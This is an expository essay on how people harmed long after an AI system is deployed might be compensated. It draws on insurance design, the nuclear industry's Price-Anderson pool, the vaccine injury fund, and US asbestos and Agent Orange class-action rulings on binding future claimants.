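A claimant who proves her case long after deployment can collect only what someone is still able to pay. The money must still be available if the developer no longer exists, be protected from the developer's earlier creditors, and be enough to compensate everyone who was harmed. A developer's own assets may meet none of these conditions. Insurance and compensation funds make someone else responsible for paying, but whether they help people whose harm appears late depends on the terms of the policy or fund.

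### Which year's policy pays

An occurrence policy covers an injury that happens during the policy period, no matter when the victim sues, while a claims-made policy covers only claims brought during that period or a limited extension after it. Trout notes that occurrence policies were common in the mid-twentieth century and that asbestos exposures from the 1950s and 1960s led to very costly lawsuits decades later. An insurer can stop renewing a claims-made policy and owe nothing for claims brought after the policy and any extension end.

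Occurrence policies help with only one kind of delay. Suppose the developer in the code case buys a new policy each calendar year. As before, the fault injures the patient in March 2035 and investigators trace it to the model in June 2037. She sues that September.

| Policy year | What happens | Occurrence policy | Claims-made policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | The developer deploys the model, which writes the faulty code | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
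| 2035 | The fault injures the patient | Pays | Pays nothing |
| 2037 | The patient sues | Pays nothing | Pays, if it covers injuries from 2035 |

The policy from 2027, the year of deployment, doesn't cover her in either form, because nobody was hurt and nobody sued that year. If the developer closes in 2033, it will have no policy in 2035 or 2037, and she will have no insurer to claim from. An occurrence policy solves the problem of the two-and-a-half-year delay between injury and lawsuit, but not the eight-year delay between deployment and injury. The victims in the open-weights and fertility cases have the same problem.

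The chatbot case may turn out better, because a psychiatric illness can develop gradually. In asbestos litigation, some courts held that the injury continued from the first exposure until the disease appeared, so the victim could draw on every policy in force during that time. If a court took this view of the chatbot user's illness, she could claim on a policy from her childhood even if the company had since closed. She would have to show that the harm had begun by then. The policy might also cover only bodily injury, which many courts read as excluding purely psychological harm.

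A developer could fill the gap by buying one policy at deployment for all the injuries its model causes over the next 25 years. Insurance for a large construction project often works similarly, covering injuries from the finished building for up to ten years. But if the policy has a single limit, early victims could use it up. If it pays at most $500 million and people hurt before 2031 collect $450 million, everyone hurt later must share the remaining $50 million. A separate limit of $20 million for each year would keep money available for people hurt later, but when a year's claims exceeded $20 million, victims would go partly unpaid even if the insurer still held hundreds of millions for later years.

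The insurer must also still be solvent when the claim is due. When an insurer fails, a state guaranty fund usually pays part of what it owed, often up to about $300,000 per claim. But in nearly every state, these funds exclude surplus lines insurers, which specialise in unusual risks. Trout expects these insurers to be the first to compete for compulsory AI cover.

### Insurers are excluding AI

Someone harmed long after an AI system is deployed also needs a policy that covers AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most cover for AI agents is now "silent", meaning that it sits in older policies that neither include nor exclude AI. The report describes the current exposure as unpriced and largely invisible to the insurers carrying it. Many of its contributors work for insurers and brokers, and they want the industry to sell more AI cover.

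Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, filed optional clauses that have let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed exclusions of their own. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have so far approved more than 80% of such exclusions.

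The standard definition of generative AI lists code among the content it can create, so a device maker whose policy contains the exclusion might have no cover when the patient in the code case sues. Cover under an occurrence policy depends on the year of injury. An insurer that adds the exclusion in 2034 therefore removes cover for an injury in 2035, even though the model wrote the faulty code in 2027.

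A few specialist insurers sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. The highest limit would pay for half of the 100 injuries in the earlier example. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It relies mainly on what insurers say in public, so it describes the cover on offer and not what an insurer would pay on a given claim. It concludes that the one really new problem for insurers is that so many businesses depend on the same few models. An insurer may be able to absorb one customer's very large loss, but a flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

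Trout and colleagues note that three developers supply over 80% of the business market for foundation models. For now, they recommend that ordinary AI policies exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, which insurers could cover separately, perhaps through a pool. The device maker's policy would then not cover the code case, because the fault began in the model. They concede that without technical logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the business using it caused a loss. Ten years after the event, the insurer and the device maker could argue over the exclusion with no evidence to settle it.

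### Compulsory insurance and its effect on safety

A government could require developers to buy cover that insurers and customers would not arrange on their own. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, call for compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. They think the largest risks may lead lawmakers to require proof that a developer could pay damages "commensurate with the potential harms" of its systems. The required cover would then rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. For example, a regulator might require $100 million for a model that drafts advertisements, $2 billion for one that can break into computer networks and $20 billion for one that could help someone build a biological weapon.

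A model's capabilities are a poor guide to some late harms. A companion chatbot could show no dangerous skills in any test and still harm the children who talk to it for hours a day. If a model's weights are published, it can become more dangerous after testing as other people retrain it or connect it to new tools. The developer in the open-weights case might meet its insurance requirement in 2027 and have far too little cover for an attack in 2033.

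Compulsory insurance might also make developers more careful, if insurers inspect them and charge risky ones more. But if insurers cannot observe how careful a developer is, the requirement can make the developer less careful, as Shavell warned. Trout argues that the effect depends on how the requirement is designed.

He expects little from a rule that makes many companies buy about $100 million of cover each and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. He thinks insurers would sell the policies, wait for claims and adjust their prices. He would instead require only the few leading developers to buy cover, about $2 billion or more each, for named catastrophes that insurers could not exclude. The developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. An insurer with that much at stake on a few customers would have to study how an accident might happen, because it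 could not afford to learn from losses.

Such cover does not exist yet. Trout estimates from talking to insurers that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of it for a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. He expects no one to sell cover much above $500 million. He proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threatening to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers refuse.

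He also prefers strict liability, because under negligence an insurer can reduce its losses by helping customers win lawsuits instead of helping them prevent injuries. He cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers sometimes hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden. Hiding this information would especially harm people who sue years later and depend on old records.

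Even a well-designed requirement would do less for slow injuries. Insurers normally raise a customer's premium after a claim, Trout explains, but the customer learns little from the increase if the claim arises from a decision made ten years earlier. Making the customer pay the first part of each loss achieves nothing if the customer has gone out of business. Some writers also suspect that underwriters charge too little for late risks, because they get credit for the sale now and their successors deal with the losses. Trout's plan is therefore better suited to a sudden disaster than to the illness in the chatbot case.

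### How reactor operators insure one another

The Price-Anderson Act, which Weil rejects as a template for AI, requires each nuclear operator to carry its own insurance and to help pay for a serious accident at any US reactor.

The Act channels claims to the operator's insurance, which covers whoever is legally responsible. A victim can collect from it whether the operator, the reactor's designer or a valve supplier was to blame. Suppliers do not need separate insurance for the same accident, so insurers can concentrate their money on the operator's policy.

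Each large nuclear power plant must carry a first layer of $500 million in private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, all operators owe retrospective premiums, which are due only after an accident. Since the latest inflation adjustment, in 2023, these premiums have been capped at about $158 million per reactor, with no more than about $24.7 million payable each year. With about 95 reactors, this second layer provides $15 billion, bringing the total to about $15.5 billion. A surcharge of up to 5% can add a little more.

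Suppose an accident at a nuclear plant causes $5 billion of damage. The plant's insurer pays the first $500 million. Reactor operators split the other $4.5 billion across 95 reactors, about $47 million per reactor, and could pay it over two years. They owe this money even if the accident has bankrupted the company that ran the plant.

The operators are liable only up to the combined total of the two layers. For damage above that total, Congress has promised only to review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary, which gives victims no right to a particular sum.

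Congress also provided for people who fall ill late. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the defendants give up most defences based on fault. They also give up any statute of limitations if the victim sues within three years of when she knew, or could reasonably have known, of her injury and its cause. Until Congress removed the requirement in 1988, she also had to sue within 20 years of the accident.

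Another provision stops early claimants from taking all the money. If a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, it generally cannot allow payments above 15% of the cap without a distribution plan. That plan must set aside a share for injuries that people may discover later, a reserve that ordinary liability insurance does not have.

No accident has yet been large enough to draw on the second layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The Commission decided that the accident was not an extraordinary occurrence, so the waivers did not apply. About 2,000 people later sued over cancers and other illnesses. Insurance was still available to pay them, but federal judges rejected the test cases because the plaintiffs could not show that they had received enough radiation.

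The nuclear system may also have made operators more careful. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how a mutual insurer owned by nuclear utilities requires its members to join an industry safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants and usually keeps its findings private. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute sent the warnings to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

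### A pool of AI developers

Trout would apply much of this model to AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. No one else would be liable, and the developers would lose most defences and have to carry insurance. He would cap their liability because he believes a limit far above $200 billion would lead developers to do less business without making them more careful.

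Suppose five developers form a pool modeled on the nuclear industry's. Each carries $500 million of insurance and promises to pay up to $4 billion after an accident, at no more than $500 million a year.

| | US nuclear pool | Invented AI pool |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 95 reactors | 5 developers |
| Insurance for one accident | $500 million | $500 million |
| Most that each member pays afterwards | $158 million | $4 billion |
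| Size of the second layer | $15 billion | $20 billion |

In a hypothetical 2033 case, an attacker uses a modified copy of one member's weights to cause $10 billion of damage. The member's insurer pays $500 million, and the five developers owe $1.9 billion each. If the member that published the weights and one other member have failed, the remaining three owe about $3.2 billion each and need more than six years to pay it. The victims still collect in full, but only because three of the publisher's competitors survived.

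If only five developers share the second layer, losing one would remove a fifth of it, about the same share the nuclear pool would lose if its largest operator, with about 20 reactors, could not pay. An AI disaster might also ruin several developers at once by scaring away customers and investors across the industry.

Reactor operators cannot easily leave their pool, because a reactor stays where it is and the regulator can shut it down if its owner stops complying. But an AI developer could retire a model, move abroad or dissolve long before anyone was hurt. A pool for AI developers would therefore have to fix each member's obligation on the day of deployment and hold security for it, such as a deposit or a bank's promise to pay.

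Published weights, unlike a reactor, can also spread to other countries. The pool's rules would have to specify whether a modified copy still counted as a member's model, and who would pay if the weights came from a foreign company that had never joined.

The other three victims would mainly have trouble meeting the definition of an accident. A hundred injuries scattered over ten years and many hospitals would probably never qualify as one catastrophic occurrence. A pool could cover them if its members also paid for individual injuries. The patient in the code case would then have to show that an AI model wrote the code but, as with market-share liability, would not have to show whose model it was.

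### The state as insurer of last resort

Some losses would be too large for any pool. Trout would have the US government promise to cover these in return for his proposed risk-based fee on each training run above a set size. Governments have sold such promises before, but priced them crudely. Nuclear operators, for example, paid a fee based on a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more safely did not reduce the fee.

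A government agency would set Trout's fee by putting a value on various disasters and surveying experts, including the developers, about how likely each one was. It would reward honest answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which experts give their own view and predict what the others will say. The agency would then pay more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the agency asks whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of causing a particular disaster within five years. Thirty percent of the experts answer yes, but on average they predicted that only 15% would. An expert who said yes scores

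ln(30 ÷ 15) = 0.69

where ln is the natural logarithm. An expert who said no scores −0.19, because 70% gave that answer and the group had predicted 85%. In theory, telling the truth earns the best expected score if most of the others are honest too. A developer would still want to understate the risk and lower its fee, so the agency could ignore its answers when setting that developer's fee.

Trout's plan would use the fees to support safety research, so a national government would have no savings from them to pay claims. It could pay from taxes instead, and it is likely to outlast any AI company. Late victims would be relying on the government's promise to pay. That promise would have to let them claim directly from the government, since a promise to reimburse the developer is worthless to them once the developer has dissolved.

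Trout also recommends an expiry date, so that the programme does not continue after private insurers can replace it. People harmed after that date by a model trained under the programme would still need its protection. Price-Anderson is a precedent, because reactors that already had licences remained covered when Congress let part of the Act lapse between 2003 and 2005.

### The vaccine injury programme

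A no-fault fund pays injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Congress created one such fund, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, in 1986. It has paid more than $4 billion, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

The money for vaccine injuries comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. The tax goes into a federal trust fund, where a manufacturer's creditors cannot reach it. The injured person files a claim against the government, and a court official called a special master decides it. If her injury is on an official list and began within a set time after the vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise she must prove that it did.

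A claim for an injury must be filed within three years of the first symptom, even if nobody yet suspects the vaccine. Melissa Cloer, a doctor, had symptoms of multiple sclerosis in 1997 after a hepatitis B vaccination, learned of a possible link in 2004 and filed in 2005. In 2011, a federal appeals court ruled that she was too late. Under the same rule, the patient in the code case would have until 1 March 2038 to file, nine months after she learned the truth, and she would have received nothing if the investigation had taken a year longer.

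The programme makes some allowance for late discoveries. When the government adds an injury to the list, people have two years to file for injuries that occurred up to eight years before the change. Since 2016, children who were in the womb when their mothers were vaccinated have also been able to claim. The child in the fertility case would need a broader rule, because she was conceived only after the drug was sold.

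The programme's supporters say that it delivers more of its money to victims than tort law does, often putting the shares at about 85% and 50%. The tort figure is reasonable. Researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated in 1986 that injured people kept a little under half of what the US tort system cost, with most of the rest going on lawyers and other legal expenses. The 85% is less certain because it depends on whether the calculation includes the salaries of special masters and government lawyers. A high share is plausible, since the programme pays claimants' lawyers separately instead of letting them take a third of the award. In return, claimants give up, among other things, any compensation for pain and suffering above $250,000, a limit unchanged since 1986.

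A list of presumed injuries would be expensive in the earlier chatbot example, where the chatbot caused 500 of 1,500 illnesses but nobody could tell which. If each illness caused a $1 million loss, a fund that presumed causation would pay $1.5 billion for $500 million of harm. It could instead pay each person a third of the loss, about $333,000. The total would then match the harm, and everyone would receive something, whereas in court all 1,500 would probably lose.

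### Proposals for AI compensation funds

Haykel suggests starting with narrow trials of no-fault compensation for harm by AI agents. One trial might cover unauthorised payments above a minimum amount made by AI systems that manage people's money. Such a fund could pay quickly because victims would soon notice the loss and could easily value it. Late injuries are slow to be noticed and hard to value. Haykel also warns that nobody has enough data on AI accidents to set contributions accurately, and that if membership were voluntary, the safest developers might leave to avoid subsidising the others.

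Victims may also live in a different country from the developer. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks to vaccine programmes and nuclear treaties for ways to compensate people harmed across borders, including strict liability and shared funds. She proposes no particular institution because she doubts rival governments would agree on binding rules. She also questions whether taxpayers should underwrite a private industry whose products may not benefit the public as clearly as vaccines do.

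For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest government support, a mutual insurer for frontier developers, and catastrophe bonds. Investors in a catastrophe bond receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The issuer holds that money from the start, so it remains available if the developer fails. But most catastrophe bonds last only a few years, so someone would have to keep issuing new ones until 2035 to cover the patient in the code case.

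A fund that depends on a tax can also run out of money if politicians let the tax lapse. The federal Superfund programme, which cleans up abandoned toxic waste sites, lost its main taxes at the end of 1995. By 2003 it had spent most of the fund's balance and relied largely on general taxation. Victims who will not appear for another decade can do little to persuade a legislature to renew a tax.

### Would a fund make developers careless?

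If a fund pays for every injury, a developer may have less reason to prevent injuries. Trout considers national compensation funds the worst form of insurance in this respect. His example is the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which draws most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. In his view, such a fund makes sense only alongside strict regulation.

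The usual answer is to base each developer's contribution on the risk it creates. In the earlier example, spending $10 million on tests would halve the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million. Testing would not reduce the contribution of a developer that owed the fund a flat $75 million, but it would save a developer that owed the expected harm $50 million in contributions, so that developer would test.

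This requires someone to measure the improvement. If the fund's assessors recognised only a tenth of it, the contribution would fall by $5 million and the developer would not test, because the tests would be worth their cost only if the assessors recognised more than a fifth. Their estimate need not be precise, but they cannot wait to correct it using claims, because many of the injuries will appear only after the developer has paid.

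A fund can also recover money from the company responsible. Haykel points out that the oil spill fund pays victims when the company cannot or will not, and then pursues the company for the cost. This preserves much of the deterrent effect of liability without making victims wait for the outcome. But the fund can recover only from a company that still exists. In the code case, a developer that closed in 2033 would pay nothing for the patient's injury in 2035 beyond what it had already contributed, so the fund would have to charge it roughly the right amount in 2027.

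## Why US class actions struggle to bind people who are not yet hurt

Money set aside for late victims doesn't help them if they have already lost the right to claim it. A developer facing many lawsuits will usually want to settle them all at once, including those not yet filed. Outside bankruptcy, the main way to attempt this in the United States is a class action. In the 1990s, the Supreme Court rejected two settlements that tried to bind people who had breathed asbestos but were not yet ill. In 2001, an appeals court ruled that a third settlement, by then 17 years old, did not bind two veterans who had become sick.

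### How a class action works

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. The others are called absent members, and most of them never meet the lawyers or come to court. The outcome still binds them, so an absent member who dislikes a settlement cannot bring the same claim again.

Class actions are most useful when each person has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If a bank overcharges a million customers by $30 each, none of them will sue alone, but a lawyer may take on the combined $30 million case. But someone with a serious illness may have a claim large enough to bring by herself, and she has much more to lose if a stranger settles it badly.

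Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal courts, and most states have similar rules. A class must have too many members for each to join the suit individually, and the members must share at least one question of law or fact. The named plaintiffs must have claims typical of the class and must protect the other members' interests fairly and adequately. Lawyers call this last requirement adequacy of representation, and a serious conflict of interest defeats it.

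A class that seeks damages must usually also show that the common questions predominate over the individual ones and that a class action is better than the other ways of resolving the dispute. If a bus crash injures 40 passengers, the main question may be whether the driver was speeding, which has one answer for all of them. If 40 people blame a chatbot for their illnesses, much of the trial may concern what it said to each of them and how ill each had been before. The court must send notice to every member it can identify with reasonable effort, and members may opt out and keep their right to sue.

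Members of a limited fund class, which is for claims on a sum too small to pay everyone, have no right to opt out. Suppose a man dies owing $3 million and leaves an estate worth $1 million. If each creditor could sue alone, the first few might take everything, so the court pays every creditor a third of what they are owed.

A judge must approve any class settlement. The parties often agree on terms first and then ask the court to certify a settlement class, which exists only so that the settlement can bind all its members. Since 2018, Rule 23 has required judges to consider whether a settlement treats members equitably relative to one another.

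### Why defendants want future claimants in the class

A company that settles only with people who are already ill still doesn't know what it will owe over the next 40 years. Lenders and buyers dislike that uncertainty, so the company will pay extra to end it. But it can also save money at the expense of future claimants.

Suppose a developer expects its product to make 200 people ill, at a cost of $1 million each. Half are already ill. Negotiators are considering two deals.

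| | To the 100 people ill now | To the 100 people who fall ill later | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal A | $60 million | $60 million | $120 million |
| Deal B | $80 million | $20 million | $100 million |

The developer prefers Deal B because it costs $20 million less. The people who are already ill also prefer it, because they receive $20 million more. Future claimants lose $40 million, but they have no one in the negotiations to object for them. A lawyer hired by the people who are already ill would fail her clients if she held out for Deal A.

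### Amchem and the asbestos workers who felt well

Asbestos can take as long as 40 years to cause disease. In the early 1990s, 20 former manufacturers of asbestos products were negotiating with lawyers who represented thousands of sick people. The companies said they would resist settling those cases unless they got some protection against future claims. They eventually settled the existing cases separately, agreeing to pay more than $200 million for one group of them. The same lawyers then brought a class action on behalf of people who had not yet sued. On 15 January 1993, the two sides filed the complaint, the companies' answer and a finished settlement with the court.

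The class the Supreme Court described in *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997) covered people exposed to the companies' asbestos at work or through someone in their household, along with their families. It may have had millions of members. More than half of the nine named plaintiffs reported existing injuries to themselves or their families and the others reported none, but each of the nine represented the whole class.

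People with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, would normally receive between $20,000 and $200,000. Other diseases had separate ranges. Healthy members would receive nothing at first, even for medical tests that some states would have made the companies pay for. If they fell ill later, they could claim under the same schedule, which did not adjust for inflation. At 3% inflation, $200,000 paid after 30 years would be worth about $82,000 in 1993 money.

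The companies could also limit how many claims they paid each year for each disease. Only a few members a year could reject the schedule and sue, a right known as a back-end opt-out. The companies could withdraw from the settlement after ten years, but most members could never leave.

Healthy members did benefit, because the companies gave up their defences, including the defence that a claim was filed too late, so nobody had to sue early to protect a claim. The trial court estimated that the companies would pay $1.3 billion to about 100,000 people in the first ten years, an average of $13,000 each.

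Casimir Balonis's case shows how the settlement could affect someone who fell ill late. By his widow's account, he had worked around asbestos in the late 1940s and learned that he had mesothelioma in May 1994, after the three-month period for opting out had ended. When he and his wife sued in Maryland, they faced a contempt of court charge for violating the federal judge's order against separate lawsuits. He died in October 1996, eight months before the Supreme Court ruled.

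The Court rejected the class by six votes to two. It held that common questions did not predominate, because members had been exposed to different products for different lengths of time, had different diseases or none, and lived under different state laws. Their shared interest in a fair settlement could not make up for these differences.

The representation was also inadequate. People who were ill wanted large payments immediately, while healthy members needed what the Court called an "ample, inflation-protected fund for the future". The terms on inflation and back-end opt-outs suggested that the healthy members' wishes had counted for less. The majority objected that nobody had bargained separately for the healthy members, so a judge could not tell what a separate negotiator might have won. It did not set a fairer price for their claims itself.

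### Ortiz and the fund that was not really limited

Fibreboard, mainly a timber company, had made asbestos products until 1971. Its most valuable asset in the litigation was an insurance policy from the late 1950s that capped each claim at $500,000 but not the total. A California court had ordered the insurer, Continental Casualty, to pay, and Continental had appealed. If Continental lost, its liability would be practically unlimited, so it insisted on "total peace", meaning a settlement that would bind every future claimant.

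The night before the appeal hearing in August 1993, the negotiators agreed to settle for $1.535 billion. Continental and another insurer would pay $1.525 billion of it. Fibreboard would contribute $10 million, all but $500,000 of it from other insurance. To stop anyone from opting out, the parties asked the court to treat the money as a limited fund.

In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard Corp.* (1999), the Supreme Court rejected Fibreboard's limited-fund settlement by seven votes to two. Traditionally, a limited fund was a definite sum too small to pay every claim, and all of it went to the claimants, who shared it fairly. Fibreboard's settlement met none of these conditions.

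The limit came from the parties' own agreement. The insurers had signed a backup deal to pay $2 billion if the class settlement failed, and the lower courts treated that figure as the most the insurance could provide, without independently estimating what a policy with no overall limit might be worth.

The settlement would also have let Fibreboard keep nearly all its own wealth. The trial court valued the company at $235 million, apart from the disputed insurance. In 1997, a buyer paid about $515 million for it and took on $85 million of its debt. The Court did not decide whether this alone would have defeated the settlement.

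The money was not divided fairly among claimants either. Some 45,000 people with existing lawsuits had settled separately on better terms, with half their money due immediately. They would be paid in full only if the class settlement succeeded or the insurance dispute was resolved. Some of their lawyers also negotiated for the class, so those lawyers had a strong incentive to accept any class settlement a judge might approve.

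The trial court had appointed a guardian to review the settlement's fairness, but nobody had negotiated separately for future claimants. The Supreme Court held that a class containing both present and future claims must be divided into subclasses, each with its own lawyer. It did not decide whether a limited fund class could ever be used for mass injuries.

This matters for AI startups, whose value can change faster than Fibreboard's did. Suppose a developer worth $300 million faces $1 billion in claims and hands over everything it has. If investors would have valued the company at $3 billion two years later, the fund was limited only because the court measured it when it did.

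### Agent Orange and the veterans who fell ill too late

During the Vietnam War, US forces sprayed the herbicide Agent Orange over forests and crops. Veterans later blamed it for cancers and other illnesses, and sued the companies that made it. The two sides settled for $180 million in May 1984, hours before the trial was due to start, according to a brief by Public Citizen (2003), an advocacy group that supported the veterans. The class included veterans who were not yet ill.

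The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, described the settlement's history in *Stephenson v. Dow Chemical Co.* (2001). The settlement fund paid $196.5 million in cash to about 52,000 people, or roughly $3,800 each, for deaths and total disabilities that occurred before the end of 1994. Another $71.3 million went to services for veterans and their families. The total exceeded the original settlement because the money had earned interest.

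The fund paid about $52 million to people whose death or disability came after the settlement date. Some of them argued that the settlement should not bind them, but the Second Circuit disagreed in 1993, partly because they could still claim from the fund. Jack Weinstein, the trial judge, had reasoned that almost all valid claims would appear by the end of 1994, given the veterans' ages and the time the diseases took to develop.

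Joe Isaacson, who had worked at a base for spray planes, was diagnosed with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma in 1996. Daniel Stephenson, a former helicopter pilot, learned in 1998 that he had a bone marrow cancer. Both were too late to claim from the fund. They sued the manufacturers, and Weinstein dismissed their cases because both men belonged to the 1984 class.

The Second Circuit reversed him. The settlement had ended every future claim but offered no money to people who fell ill after 1994, and nobody had represented those people separately. Relying on *Amchem* and *Ortiz*, the judges held that the settlement could not bind the two men. They did not decide whether Agent Orange had caused either man's illness.

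The manufacturers appealed to the Supreme Court in *Dow Chemical Co. v. Stephenson* (2003), where their lawyer stressed that the 1984 judgment was final. One justice took no part and the other eight split evenly, which left Stephenson's victory in place but set no precedent. The Court sent Isaacson's case back because of a separate dispute over whether it belonged in federal court.

Fourteen other sets of plaintiffs eventually joined the two families. In 2008, the Second Circuit ruled against them all, accepting the manufacturers' defence that they had made the herbicide to the government's specifications. Veterans who fell ill before 1995 were bound by the settlement and could receive a few thousand dollars. Those who fell ill later won the right to sue, but suing brought them no compensation.

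### Should an old settlement stay closed?

The three cases support a general argument against binding future claimants. A judgment binds absent people only if someone represented them adequately. People who are already ill compete for money with people who may fall ill later, so one lawyer cannot adequately represent both. Notice does not solve the problem, because someone who does not know she was exposed has no reason to opt out. Critics have answered each of these claims.

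The rule about adequate representation is older than modern class actions. In *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940), white property owners in Chicago tried to enforce an agreement that kept Black families out of their neighbourhood. They relied on an earlier class judgment upholding the agreement. The Supreme Court held that the judgment did not bind owners who opposed the agreement, because those trying to enforce it could not represent them.

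Few lawyers dispute that principle, but they disagree about how often a court may revisit whether a class was adequately represented. The Washington Legal Foundation (2003), an advocacy group that supported the manufacturers, argued that once a trial court has examined the representation and an appeals court has approved it, nobody should be able to challenge it in a new lawsuit. Otherwise, the group argued, no settlement would ever be final. Weinstein had warned years earlier that defendants would not agree to class settlements unless they could set a definite limit on what they owed.

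This objection is serious because future claimants need settlements too. A company will offer less money, or none, if it expects that the settlement won't bind many of them. It will also have less reason to keep a fund open for decades if it must defend lawsuits at the same time.

But the ruling in *Stephenson* was narrower than its critics' warnings suggest. It freed people who had given up their rights in return for nothing, and no earlier court had considered whether anyone represented them. Veterans who had fallen ill in time to claim were still bound. A defendant could avoid the same result by keeping the fund open for as long as people might fall ill. That may be expensive, but it is part of the price of ending those people's claims.

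The harder question is how long to keep a fund open when nobody knows how slowly an illness develops. Weinstein had years of medical evidence about Agent Orange when he concluded that ten years would be enough. A judge in 2030 choosing a closing date for an AI settlement would have much less evidence.

### Competing for the same money

Justice Breyer, who dissented in part in *Amchem*, accepted that present and future claimants had conflicting interests, but pointed out that nearly every case involving slow diseases has such conflicts. Even two victims of the same car crash compete if the driver has little money. He thought the trial judge, who had heard five weeks of evidence, was better placed than the Supreme Court to decide whether the conflict was serious.

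He also listed benefits for healthy members, including the waived defences and a right to further payment if a milder illness turned into cancer. An inflation adjustment might have been worth less than the majority assumed if most members were old. The trial judge had added that the named plaintiffs would want good terms for every disease because they might develop any of them.

That last argument works for a healthy named plaintiff because she does not know whether she will fall ill next year, in 30 years or never, so she has reason to care about all three possibilities. It does not work for someone who already has mesothelioma, which usually kills within a year or two, because he has little reason to care about an inflation adjustment in 2023.

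Separate subclasses are the obvious remedy, and *Ortiz* requires them. In the earlier example, a lawyer who represented only future claimants could refuse Deal B. But subclasses can multiply. Fibreboard's insurance had expired in 1959, so people exposed before then had more valuable claims than people exposed afterwards. The Court said these two groups also needed separate lawyers. Breyer quoted Weinstein's view that each new subclass reveals more conflicts and makes settlement harder. The majority accepted that there must be a limit to subdividing a class but did not set one.

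A separate lawyer for people not yet hurt may not bargain hard either. If the court will pay her from the settlement, she earns nothing unless the case settles. She doesn't know her clients, and they may not complain for 20 years. The Supreme Court has remarked that a lawyer who could soon earn an enormous fee may stop pressing for more sooner than one with a single client.

In *Mass Torts in a World of Settlement* (2007), the law professor Richard Nagareda argued that large settlements are a form of governance, in which private lawyers design a compensation system that replaces lawsuits for present and future claimants. On this view, future claimants need the kinds of protection that people have against a government agency, such as public oversight and limits on officials' self-interest. These protections matter more than whether each group had its own lawyer in a conventional lawsuit.

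Nagareda suggested giving the lawyers for present claimants a financial stake in how future claimants fare. In the example, a lawyer who receives a quarter of what the people already ill are paid would earn $15 million from Deal A and $20 million from Deal B. If she instead received an eighth of the total paid to both groups, she would earn $15 million from Deal A and $12.5 million from Deal B. She would then prefer Deal A, which treats the two groups equally.

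This deals with the conflict more directly than hiring another lawyer. But an agency gets its power from a legislature, which voters can replace, while the lawyers in *Amchem* chose themselves. The *Amchem* majority thought a national compensation scheme might well be the best answer for asbestos victims, but held that Congress would have to create it. Congress debated an asbestos fund in the following decade but never passed one.

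### Notice to people who feel well

The organisers of the *Amchem* settlement spent millions of dollars on notice. More than six million people received it directly, and television and newspaper advertisements reached millions more. Every notice explained that people did not have to be ill to belong to the class. The campaign was a good candidate for sufficient notice to healthy people, if such notice is possible at all.

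The Supreme Court did not rule on whether the notice was adequate, but doubted that any notice could be for a class that included people exposed to asbestos but not yet ill. Some members did not know they had been exposed. Others knew but could not judge whether to stay in the class, because they could not tell whether they would fall ill or how seriously. Future spouses of asbestos workers could not have known that the notice concerned them.

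In the Agent Orange case, notice failed because of its wording and timing. The deadline for opting out was 1 May 1984, six days before the settlement. According to Public Citizen, the notice sent before that date described the class as people who "were injured". A later notice mentioned veterans who were not yet ill but gave them no new chance to opt out. Since 2003, Rule 23 has let a judge refuse to approve a settlement unless class members get a second chance to opt out.

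One answer is that notice matters less than good representation, because a capable lawyer who fights for a better settlement may help a healthy person more than a notice would. In 1993, the Second Circuit said that individual notice and a right to opt out would probably do little good for people unaware of an injury. Most people ignore legal notices even when they are already owed money.

People who are still healthy cannot make an informed choice about opting out of a class action, so adequate representation is their only protection. A back-end opt-out would restore some of that choice by letting them decide once they know they are ill, but the versions in the asbestos settlements were too weak. In *Ortiz*, a dissatisfied claimant had to go through mediation and arbitration before suing, could recover no more than $500,000, and might wait ten years to receive all of it.

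Raskolnikov's *Is There a Future for Future Claimants After Amchem Products* (1998) proposes a compulsory limited fund that would pay present and future claimants roughly the same share of their losses. Nobody could opt out, so healthy people would not lose a choice that others kept. Equal shares would also remove the incentive to choose Deal B, as long as the estimate of future claims is sound.

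### What happens without a settlement

The best argument for binding future claimants is that their right to sue may be worthless. A committee of federal judges warned in 1991 that asbestos companies were running out of money and that people who fell ill later might receive nothing. Justice Breyer cited the committee's finding that legal and other costs consumed 61 cents of every dollar spent on asbestos litigation.

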